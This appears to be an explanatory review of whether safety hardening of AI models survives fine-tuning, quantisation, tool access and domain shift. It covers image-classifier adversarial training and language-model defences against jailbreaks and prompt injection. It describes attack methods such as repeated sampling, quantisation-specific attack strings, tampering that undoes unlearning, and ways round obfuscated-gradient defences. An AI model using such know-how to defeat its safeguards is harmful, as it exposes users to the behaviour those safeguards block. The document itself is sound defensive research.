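# Why hardening an AI model through its parameters may not survive changes in how it is deployed

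## Hardening a model through its parameters, and what can change afterwards

Hardening an AI model through its parameters means changing the model itself, usually by further training, so that it resists attack or refuses harmful requests. Researchers first did this with programs that label images, and developers now do it with nearly every leading language model. They test the hardened model, record how often attacks still succeed, and put it into use. Conditions then differ from those of the test, because people type requests that nobody tried in the laboratory, retrain the model for their own business, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, or connect it to email and a web browser. The original test results don't show how much of the measured protection remains after these changes.

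### What parameters are and how training sets them

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes a new number on. Those connection strengths are the parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program gives the network an example, such as a sentence with its next word missing, and calculates a score, called the loss, for how wrong the network's prediction was. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the loss, and changes it slightly in that direction. One round of these changes, called a gradient step, turns p into p − η∇L(p), where p is the full list of parameters,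 L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A refusal that a model has learnt this way is stored in the same parameters as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so any later process that changes those parameters may change the refusal too. A developer therefore cannot lock the refusal in place as they could a line of code.

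The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes training as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pretrain a model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular standards of behaviour. In post-training, developers refine the base model by fine-tuning it on example answers and by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people rate highly. Safety training is part of this stage, which is much cheaper than pretraining. Developers then combine the model with other software to build a system. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Training often continues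 after release, when the developer updates the model or a customer fine-tunes it on their own small dataset.

### Changing the model, or guarding it from outside

Developers have several ways to harden a model through its parameters. In adversarial training, they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. Safety training uses examples and feedback to teach the model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning tries to suppress particular knowledge the model has already learned, such as knowledge about biological weapons. Data filtering removes dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. Tamper-resistant training aims to create safeguards that remain even when someone retrains the model to remove them.

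System-level safeguards work from outside the model. A filter can block a suspicious request before the model reads it, or a harmful answer before the user does. Access rules limit who may use the model, monitors look for signs of misuse, and a sandbox restricts which files and websites an AI agent (a model that uses tools to pursue a goal) can touch. A company can replace a filter quickly, without retraining the model. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can run it without the developer's filter. Hardening through parameters is appealing largely because it is copied along with the model.

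Hardening also does some good. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adversarial training is almost universal on state-of-the-art models. Developers' own figures show that the success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, though it was still fairly high at the end of that period. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) concludes that even a hardened model is only one layer of protection and needs others around it. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) makes a similar case for the small models that people run on their own machines, where compression and later modification may alter safety behaviour.

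### Inputs, parameters and the surrounding system

The behaviour of a deployed model depends on the input x, the parameters p and the surrounding system s, so we can write it as f(x; p, s). The line between x and s is partly a matter of convention. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation, L(P; φ), for a system's response to a prompt P, where φ includes both the operator's standing instructions and the settings that control how random the output is.

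A developer who tests a hardened model learns about f(x; p₀, s₀) for a finite set of inputs x, with one version of the parameters, p₀, inside one system, s₀. Deployment can change the inputs, the parameters or the system, and all three can easily change over a single model's lifetime.

A developer might harden a model, find that it refuses nearly every harmful request in the test set, and publish the parameters. The inputs then change at once, because users rephrase requests, write in other languages, and split a forbidden task into pieces that look innocent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. One crowd-sourcing effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

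An insurance company then fine-tunes the model on its claims letters. This changes the parameters, although nobody at the company intends to alter the safety training. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported that fine-tuning on harmless, popular datasets somewhat weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat. Those models are old, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) still treats the effect as an open problem.

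Next the company wants the model on its assessors' phones, so an engineer quantises it, which changes the parameters again by rounding them so that they can be stored at lower numerical precision. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found in *Jagged Robustness* that quantising Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, could weaken its safeguards while its truthfulness stayed more stable. They also built strings of text that had no effect on the full model when added to a request, but broke the safeguards of the quantised versions. A tester who had tried those strings on the original would have recorded a pass. The kinds of change can therefore interact, and passing tests on many inputs at p₀ does not guarantee passing on the same inputs at p₁.

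Finally, the company gives the model access to email, a customer database and a browser. This changes the system and also its inputs, because the model now reads web pages and messages that strangers wrote. The model can also take actions as well as produce text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts this wider software, including any private data and tools the model can reach, as part of what an attacker can exploit. Researchers disagree about whether safety is a property of the model at all once it works inside such a system.

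None of these steps needed an attacker. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) adds hardware faults and noise in the parameters to the list of mundane changes that may be enough to degrade safety behaviour. Attackers can also make some of these changes on purpose. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in the classic attack on an image classifier, the attacker could alter only the input, whereas a developer who wants a model to withstand hostile fine-tuning must defend against someone who can alter both the input and the model. They also note that companies update closed models without announcing it, so an outside researcher testing one may not know which p and which s a published result refers to.

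### What an attack test can establish

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as an integral part of the defence, because without one no experiment could properly prove the defence wrong. Threat models for image classifiers can be exact. For example, the attacker knows everything about the network but can change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Language models have no comparable limit on the input, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it.

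Carlini and colleagues also insist that, in fairness, an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't break the defence, though it may be useful research. The same rule applies to all hardening through parameters. If a method was claimed only to withstand hostile prompts, its failure after fine-tuning doesn't disprove the claim. The insurance company has still lost its protection, because the claim didn't cover fine-tuning.

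Within a threat model, the usual measurement is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the behaviour that the defence was meant to prevent. Tests differ in which attempts they count. An average-case test draws inputs from some distribution, records how often the model fails, and takes the mean. A worst-case test looks for the most damaging input that the threat model allows. For an image classifier, Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case measure as

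E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within distance ε of x.

For each image x with correct label y, the tester finds the nearby image x′ on which the classifier does worst, then averages the loss on these worst cases over all images. Training the parameters to minimize this average gives the min-max objective behind adversarial training for images. The average-case version has no maximum, and a few hundred or a few thousand samples will estimate it well. The maximum in the worst-case version is usually intractable to compute exactly, so testers approximate it by attacking the classifier.

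The two measures can differ greatly. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an adversary who can search for the failure doesn't have to rely on chance to find it.

Repeating a request can have a similar effect without any search. If a harmful request succeeds 1% of the time and the attacker may repeat it 392 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took that number of attempts from a published comparison in which one attack had 392 tries per request and the other had one. In their own experiment, they gave Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests without using any attack technique. A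 success rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the number of attempts.

The same experiment also calls for caution because many of its 160 "harmful" requests were harmless. One was a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Another language model often judges which answers count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems each actually fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two, one system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%.

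A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, provided the output really is harmful, but a failed attack shows only that this attack, with this much effort, found nothing. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender would have to show that no attack works, and can never try them all. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour a tester finds is therefore only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave. NIST notes that the widely used learning algorithms also lack security proofs of the kind on which modern cryptography often relies, so developers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

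A defence can score well because the attack used to test it was weak. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a defence called Absorb, which has a reported robustness of 82%. The paper's analysis indicates that the true figure could be far lower, because carefully chosen strings could defeat the defence even if current attacks do not reliably find them. Absorb probably scores well because it adds randomness, which makes the attack's search harder. The paper also cautions against reading too much into the worst case alone. A defence that a perfect attacker could beat may still stop most real attackers, and its practical value also depends on how often it blocks harmless requests.

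### What it means for protection to survive

Hardening can partly survive a change. Let B be the unhardened model's score on some harmful task, H the hardened model's score, and H′ the hardened model's score after the change. The original protection was B − H and the remaining protection is B − H′, so the surviving share is (B − H′)/(B − H). A full account also includes how the hardening affected the model's ordinary usefulness.

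Che and colleagues' results show why both halves are necessary. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 0.25. They then attacked the models by changing the prompts and by tampering with the parameters or internal signals. The last column of the table gives scores on a general test of long written answers, where the random baseline is 0.10.

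| Model | Hazardous biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

If B is the original model's 0.70, representation rerouting kept about 95% of its protection when the inputs changed and about 9% when the model itself changed. A developer who tested only with prompts would have called it a success, which might be fair for a model whose parameters never change. Tamper Attack Resistance kept roughly 81% of its protection under the strongest tampering, by far the best result of the eight. But the resulting model could barely write, a problem Che and colleagues describe as one of basic fluency. That loss makes the 81% much less impressive because, as Rando and colleagues remark,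 a defence can always produce a safe but useless model by making it refuse every request.

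## Image classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The classic case is a photograph that a classifier labels correctly until the attacker adjusts its pixels, usually by too little for a person to notice. Ordinary classifiers have almost no defence against this. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of one on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The classifier labelled 95.01% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but 0.00% after an attack that could move each pixel by up to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A network hardened by adversarial training labelled 87.25% correctly before the attack and 45.84% after it.

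The 45.84% is the hardened network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly under attack. This is a large improvement from zero, though hardening lowered ordinary accuracy by about eight points. But the figure covers only one kind of attack on one collection of images, with the parameters unchanged after training.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for the parameters p that make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

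min over p of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x + δ; p), y) ], with the maximum over all perturbations δ of size at most e.

The inner maximum stands for the attacker, who wants the perturbation that does the most damage. The outer minimum stands for the developer, who wants parameters that keep the loss low even then. The training program approximates the maximum with an attack called projected gradient descent:

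1. The program takes a batch of images and usually shifts each one to a random starting point within the permitted distance e.
2. It holds the parameters still and works out, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss.
3. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has now strayed further from its original value than e allows, the program pulls it back to the limit.
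4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, typically seven or ten times.
5. It then holds the altered images still and takes one gradient step on the parameters, to lower the loss on those images with their correct labels.
6. It goes on to the next batch and builds new perturbations from scratch, because the new parameters have different weak points.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to x′ₖ₊₁ = Π(x′ₖ + a · sign(∇ₓL)), where a is the size of the step and Π pulls the image back inside the limit. This uses the same slope calculation as ordinary training, but changes the pixels to increase the loss instead of changing the parameters to reduce it. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), fine-tuning with ten attack steps per image takes about ten times as much computation. A popular variant called TRADES keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for any difference between the model's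 predictions on the clean and perturbed versions.

### Different ways to measure a small change

The "size at most e" in the objective can be measured in several ways. An L∞ (per-pixel) limit caps the change to any single pixel, so an attacker can tint the whole picture faintly. An L1 (total-change) limit caps the sum of all the changes, so an attacker can black out a few spots. An L2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

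A simple classifier shows why the choice matters. It multiplies each of 100 pixels by a weight, adds the results, and picks a label according to whether the total is above or below zero. Weights A are 0.1 on every pixel, and weights B are 1 on a single pixel and 0 on the other 99. Suppose that, for a certain image, both put the total on the correct side of zero by a margin of 1.

If the attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.2, each of the 100 changes lowers A's margin by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Together they lower it by 2.0, which flips the label. The same attack lowers B's margin by only 0.2, because 99 of the changes have no effect. If the attacker can instead change the pixels by a total of up to 2, the best attack puts the whole change on the pixel with the largest weight. This lowers A's margin by only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, but lowers B's by 2 × 1 = 2.0.

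| Weights | Clean margin | After per-pixel attack (0.2) | After total-change attack (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.1 on every pixel | 1 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| B: 1 on one pixel | 1 | 0.8 | −1.0 |

Each classifier survives one attack and fails the other. In general, a perturbation δ changes the total by w · δ, where w is the list of weights, and the most that an attacker can achieve is

max w · δ over ‖δ‖ ≤ e = e‖w‖*,

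the budget times the dual norm of the weights. Each way of measuring a perturbation has its own dual. For the per-pixel budget it is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 10 for A and 1 for B. For the total-change budget it is the largest absolute weight, 0.1 for A and 1 for B. The L2 norm is its own dual and equals 1 for both classifiers, so a tester who used only L2 attacks would find them equally robust.

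Adversarial training with the per-pixel budget would select B over A, even though the other attack breaks B. A classifier with weights of 0.25 on 16 pixels would lose 0.8 to the first attack and 0.5 to the second, so it would survive both if the image still gave it a margin of 1. But a developer would have a reason to look for such a compromise only if they had thought of both attacks.

### Transfer between types of perturbation

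Deep networks aren't linear, so experiments are needed to find out whether they behave like this. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used ResNet-50, a common network design, and photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They used five types of attack at six or seven strengths each, 32 attacks in all. Three types were L∞, L2 and L1. The fourth altered the image in the compressed form that JPEG files use, and the fifth, elastic deformation, bent and stretched the image by moving its pixels. They hardened networks against each type at a range of strengths, then tested every hardened network against every attack.

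Elastic deformation gave the clearest result. Networks hardened against strong elastic attacks generally got better at resisting them but worse at resisting the other four types. Hardening can therefore make a network more vulnerable to attacks outside its threat model, as well as fail to protect against them. L2 training did slightly better overall than the more common L∞ training, because it was a little less accurate against L∞ attacks but somewhat more accurate against every other type.

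Comparisons like these are easy to get wrong because an elastic attack of strength 4 has no natural equivalent in pixel brightness. Kang and colleagues chose each range so that training against the weakest attack barely affected ordinary accuracy, while training against the strongest greatly reduced it. They drew only conclusions that would hold however the strengths were matched. They also showed that deliberately lopsided ranges make L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they do in the full results. The elastic figures remain in some doubt because the researchers were not confident that their search had found the worst deformations.

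### A theory of unforeseen attacks

A grid of results shows which types transferred in one experiment, but a developer wants to know when to expect transfer. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) formulate this as a mathematical problem in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. The source threat model S contains the perturbations used in training, and the target T contains those the attacker can use. An attacker is unforeseen if T includes everything in S and more. L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses under S and T. The developer can estimate L_S and wants an upper bound on the gap L_T − L_S.

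The limit depends on a quantity called variation. A classifier consists of a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final stage that turns those numbers into a label. The variation of h under a threat model N is

V(h, N) = E [ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ], with the maximum over all pairs x₁, x₂ that N allows for an image x.

V(h, T) measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of a single image. If moving the features by one unit changes the loss by at most c, then L_T − L_S ≤ c · V(h, T).

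The developer doesn't know T and so can't calculate V(h, T) either. Dai and colleagues address this with an expansion function s, which satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h that training might produce. When such a function exists, reducing variation under the known attack also lowers the upper limit on variation under the unknown one. It doesn't always exist; for example, if S contains only the unaltered image, V(h, S) is zero for every h and can't be used to infer anything about T. They prove that s exists and is a straight line when the feature extractor is linear, its weights are not too lopsided, and the attacks have the kinds of budget described above.

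Even a straight line can allow a large gap between the variation measured in training and the variation under a wider threat. In the 100-pixel example, the variation under the per-pixel budget is 4 for A and 0.4 for B. (These are twice the earlier figures because the two images in a pair can move in opposite directions.) If the attacker may use either budget, the variation is 4 for both, so B loses the tenfold advantage it had on the measure available during training.

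Variation regularisation, the practical proposal, adds the variation under S, multiplied by an adjustable weight λ, to the adversarial training loss. The main test used a small network, ResNet-18, hardened on CIFAR-10 against per-pixel changes of 8/255. The wider set of attacks added larger per-pixel changes, L2 changes, recolouring and small spatial distortions. Without the regularisation, the network classified 47.47% of images correctly under the attack it had trained on, and 2.48% correctly under every one of the attacks. With it, the share classified correctly under every attack rose to 12.59%, while accuracy under the training attack hardly changed. Accuracy on clean images fell from 82.83% to 72.91%. The trade-off was much better when the network had trained on L2 attacks instead. The share classified correctly under every attack rose from 0.33% to 11.77%, and clean accuracy fell by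 about three points.

These relative gains are large, but they still leave a classifier wrong on nearly nine images in ten. Dai and colleagues say their bounds can be quite loose and they don't know whether an expansion function exists for neural networks in general. However, they measured variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope covered all of them. Training on a broader attack may help more. Networks trained on perceptual attacks, which limit how different two images look, reached 27.8% accuracy on a somewhat easier combination of attacks, and the regularisation added only one percentage point.

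### Unseen perturbations in 2025 and 2026

Newer classifiers still lose much of their robustness when the size of a perturbation is measured with a different norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) covers ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened image classifiers. Averaged over several norms, their robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower than against L∞ alone, and on each model's worst norm it was 23.5 points lower on average. L1 attacks consistently reduced the accuracy of the L∞-trained models the most. Weights B had the same weakness, though a linear example can only suggest why deep networks do.

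Training against several norms at once gives modest improvements. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) presents a method that routes images among specialist sub-networks and aims to resist L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. On CIFAR-100, it classified 18.23% of images correctly under all three attacks, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it classified 39.65% correctly under all three, compared with 73.58% on unperturbed images. The method was designed for these three norms, so there is no reason to expect similar accuracy against a new kind of attack, such as a spatial distortion.

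Classifiers differ partly because of choices that developers make before hardening starts. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports 7,200 measurements on 40 pretrained networks, each fine-tuned with L∞ adversarial training on six modest datasets. The tests covered L1 and L2 attacks as well as everyday damage such as snow, blur and JPEG compression. Older convolutional designs often did best if they had first learned from large labelled datasets, even though many developers now prefer networks built around attention, the mechanism behind language models. TRADES also beat plain adversarial training overall. The networks had between 5 and 90 million parameters, so the results may not extend to much larger ones.

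Developers could also plan to update the model as new attacks turn up. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer who hardens a classifier, deploys it and then learns of an attack that beats it. Fine-tuning on the new attack changes the model's parameters and reduces its robustness to the old one. To limit this loss, the paper proposes a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's raw scores away from those for the clean image. The penalty follows from a bound that, unlike the 2022 one, doesn't require the new attack to include the old. In a sequence of L2, spatial and recolouring attacks, the penalty brought a 5.48% gain in accuracy, counting an image as correct only if the classifier withstood all three attacks on it. The formal goal includes a grace period after each new attack is discovered,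 during which the developer accepts weaker protection. This seems realistic, though it leaves users exposed until the developer has heard of the attack and fixed the model.

### Pictures from somewhere else

A deployed classifier may also face the same kind of attack on a kind of picture it was not trained on. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, hardened ResNet-50 networks on images from several domains and tested them on a domain left out of training. With the PACS dataset, for instance, a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then be tested on sketches. They also trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from four hospitals and tested them on images from a fifth. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 2/255, and the tests used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.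 The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks in percent.

| Images | Familiar domains, clean | Familiar domains, attacked | New domain, clean | New domain, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (artistic styles) | 92.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.0 | 52.3 | 52.2 | 34.0 |
| VLCS (photo collections) | 79.7 | 58.8 | 69.2 | 47.1 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.6 | 52.9 | 27.5 | 4.0 |
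| Tissue images (hospitals) | 95.3 | 83.3 | 91.4 | 61.0 |

Ordinary networks scored below 2% in every test under attack, so nearly all of the accuracy under attack came from the hardening. On four of the five datasets, about 65% to 80% of that accuracy remained after the move. This is much better than the usual result when the type of attack changes.

Accuracy under attack can fall on new images because the network recognises them less well or because its correct answers are easier for an attacker to overturn. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy roughly separates the two, since it gives the share of correct answers that withstand attack. On PACS, that share was 82% in the familiar domains and 75% in the new one, so most of the loss came from ordinary trouble with an unfamiliar style. At the new hospital, clean accuracy fell by only four points, but the share of correct answers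 that withstood attack fell from 87% to 67%. A hospital that checked only clean accuracy would have missed the 22-point drop in accuracy under attack.

The wildlife-camera dataset is the exception. Accuracy on unaltered images collapsed, and only about one in seven of the remaining correct answers stayed correct under attack. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains, which is fair for the other four datasets.

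Visual similarity to the training images doesn't seem to predict such failures. The same researchers also tested certified robustness, in which a classifier averages its predictions over many noisy copies of an image and can then guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size will change the answer. Among the PACS domains, photographs were the least similar to the training images by a standard measure, yet the classifier kept the most certified robustness on them. The average guaranteed size fell by only about 6% on PACS, while the drop in certified accuracy at the new hospital was four times the drop on PACS. The network's initial robustness was a better predictor. TRADES produced higher accuracy under attack than the simpler method in the familiar domains of all five datasets, and in the new domains too.

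### Retraining for a new task

Developers rarely have enough labelled images to train a classifier from scratch, so they usually take a network already trained on a large dataset and retrain some or all of it on their own images, just as companies fine-tune language models. Shafahi and colleagues asked how much robustness a hardened network keeps when it is retrained only on clean images.

They first looked for the part of the network that made it robust. They divided a hardened network into 17 blocks, reset the last few, and retrained those on clean images. Replacing only the final layers didn't reduce robustness, but it dropped suddenly as they replaced more blocks. The earlier layers, which turn pixels into features, therefore seem to provide most of the robustness.

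If so, a developer should be able to keep the protection by freezing those layers. The researchers took a network hardened on CIFAR-100, where its robust accuracy was 22.76%, and retrained only its last layer for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 72.05% on clean images and 17.70% under attack. When they retrained the whole network with almost no constraint, its clean accuracy was 89.07%, higher than the 87.25% of the network hardened directly on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy under attack was only 0.61%.

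A compromise is to retrain the whole network while discouraging its features from drifting. Shafahi and colleagues did this by adding λ‖z(x) − z₀(x)‖ to the loss, where z₀(x) is the list of features that the original hardened network computes for an image and z(x) is the current list. At λ = 0.005 the network scored 79.35% on clean images and 17.61% under attack. Its clean accuracy was seven points higher than the frozen version's, with practically no loss of robustness. Both versions were still far less accurate under attack than a directly hardened network, which scored 45.84%. The method makes most sense for a developer with very few images per class. In that setting, retraining only the last layer also beat fine-tuning on accuracy under attack.

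In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (ICCV 2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked robustness step by step during fine-tuning. They used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, which had been trained on 14 million images but not hardened. They therefore measured the modest robustness that an ordinary network shows against very small attacks of 1/255, and left hardened networks to future work.

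The researchers fine-tuned 231 models on six datasets with seven methods. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, and linear probing updates only the final classification layer. The other five update between 0.07% and 3.97% of the model. BitFit changes only the constant that each unit adds to its weighted inputs, LoRA adds small matrices to the attention layers, and IA3 learns factors that scale the signals inside the network. Adapter inserts small trainable modules between layers, and Compacter does the same with fewer parameters.

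On Caltech-256, a dataset of 256 kinds of object, four of the methods reached about 90% ordinary accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues think that the model uses general features from pretraining in the early steps, and later learns details that predict the label in the new dataset but that a tiny perturbation can alter. A developer who waits for ordinary accuracy to level off would lose more than half of the model's peak robust accuracy.

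To compare the methods, they plotted accuracy against robustness throughout training, kept the points that no other point beat on both measures, and measured the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better trade-off.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
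| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| IA3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The paper recommends BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones, but BitFit's areas are better than that recommendation suggests. BitFit beats the average by 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100. Compacter beats it by 24% on Caltech-256, 34.6% on CUB-200 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs, but BitFit comes within 0.01 of Compacter on all three. (The abstract gives the 57.5% figure for Caltech-256, which doesn't fit the areas.) The areas don't show that BitFit's robustness peaks higher but then declines faster, so a developer using it would have to stop fine-tuning at the right moment.

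It is less clear why full fine-tuning does poorly. The paper offers a small linear model in which updating more parameters lets a classifier rely on weaker clues. But full fine-tuning in that model doubles every weight, which can't change any prediction, so the support has to come from the experiments. The ranking in those experiments also depends on the kind of robustness. When the test was a new visual style instead of an attack, full fine-tuning did best, at about 73%, and linear probing did worst, at about 61%.

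Linear probing also freezes everything except the last layer, as the method that preserved robustness in 2019 did, but the results differ because the starting networks differ. Freezing a hardened network preserves its robust features, whereas an ordinary network has little robustness to preserve, so freezing only stops it from adapting. Full fine-tuning performs best overall in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, but that fine-tuning included attacks. A developer who can repeat adversarial training on the new task should probably update the whole network, and one who can't should start from a hardened network and change its features as little as possible.

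All of these robust accuracies also depend on the strength of the attack used to measure them. When Shafahi and colleagues added five hidden layers on top of an ImageNet network that had not been hardened, its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 appeared to rise from 0.00% to 6.61%. They suspected that the extra layers had flattened the slopes that the attack follows, a problem related to obfuscated gradients, and accuracy fell back to 0.00% when they tried an attack with a different loss function.

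## Defences retested by attackers who know how they work

The problem that Shafahi and colleagues suspected was already common in published defences a year earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine image defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their papers all claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks beat six of those completely and one partly. The attacks stayed within each paper's own threat model, so they disproved the original claims.

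### How obfuscated gradients hide weak points

A defence obfuscates gradients when its design makes the slope that projected gradient descent follows missing, wrong or useless.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 before the classifier receives the image. If g is the rounding step, the slope that the attack tries to follow is

g′(x) × (the slope of the loss at the rounded image).

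Rounding is flat between its jumps, so g′(x) is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. The attack therefore has no direction to move in, and the tester records a success for the defence. But changing a pixel from 14 to 16 still changes its rounded value from 10 to 20, so images that fool the classifier may be within the attacker's reach. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace the zero slope with an estimate and continue the attack.

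Other defences hid the slope by adding randomness, so that each measurement gave a different direction, or by passing the image through so many successive calculations that the slope shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. Athalye and colleagues bypassed each of these methods. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last.

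Adversarial training with the min-max objective held up much better. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against per-pixel changes of about 8/255, and none of the new attacks contradicted its developers' claims. The ninth defence also trained on attacks, but it took its strongest ones from a separate network trained beforehand. It kept only 15% accuracy, even though the attacker could change each pixel only half as much. Two defences are too few to prove much, but language-model researchers later encountered the same difference between attacks prepared in advance and attacks built afresh during training.

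The 2018 paper also listed warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attacker without access to the network doing better than one with access. Researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass, although the paper had warned that it might be incomplete. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a defence that showed none of the signs but whose gains still came from obfuscation. The defence adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, the network scored 50.94% under attack without noise and 60.60% against the same attack with one version of the noise. When the attacker averaged over many samples of the noise, the score fell to 44.50%, about six points lower than without noise.

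### Training language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model reads.

Refusing is usually a good response to a jailbreak but can be a poor one to an injection. If a claimant hides an instruction in a letter to the insurance company, the company still needs its assistant to process the claim. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate alongside how often the model finishes the user's task, both with and without an attack.

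Three well-known defences try to build resistance to these attacks into the parameters. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks by training a model to divert the internal signals that would otherwise lead to a harmful answer. It is the source of the representation rerouting that Che and colleagues tested. StruQ targets prompt injection by using reserved markers to separate the user's instruction from the data and training the model to ignore any instructions in the data.

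MetaSecAlign belongs to a family of defences that began with SecAlign, which gives the model two answers to each training example x. The good answer, y⁺, follows the user's instruction, and the bad answer, y⁻, follows the planted one. Training widens the gap

log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x),

so the model learns to avoid the bad answer as well as to produce the good one. AIhub's *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries StruQ and preference optimization SecAlign* (2025) reports a test in which planted text tried to make the model start its answer with a particular word. The most effective of several attacks succeeded 45% of the time against StruQ and 8% against SecAlign, although some of the attacks were much more sophisticated than those in training. MetaSecAlign later reported a success rate of only 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, travel and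 office tasks while its tools return text that contains planted instructions.

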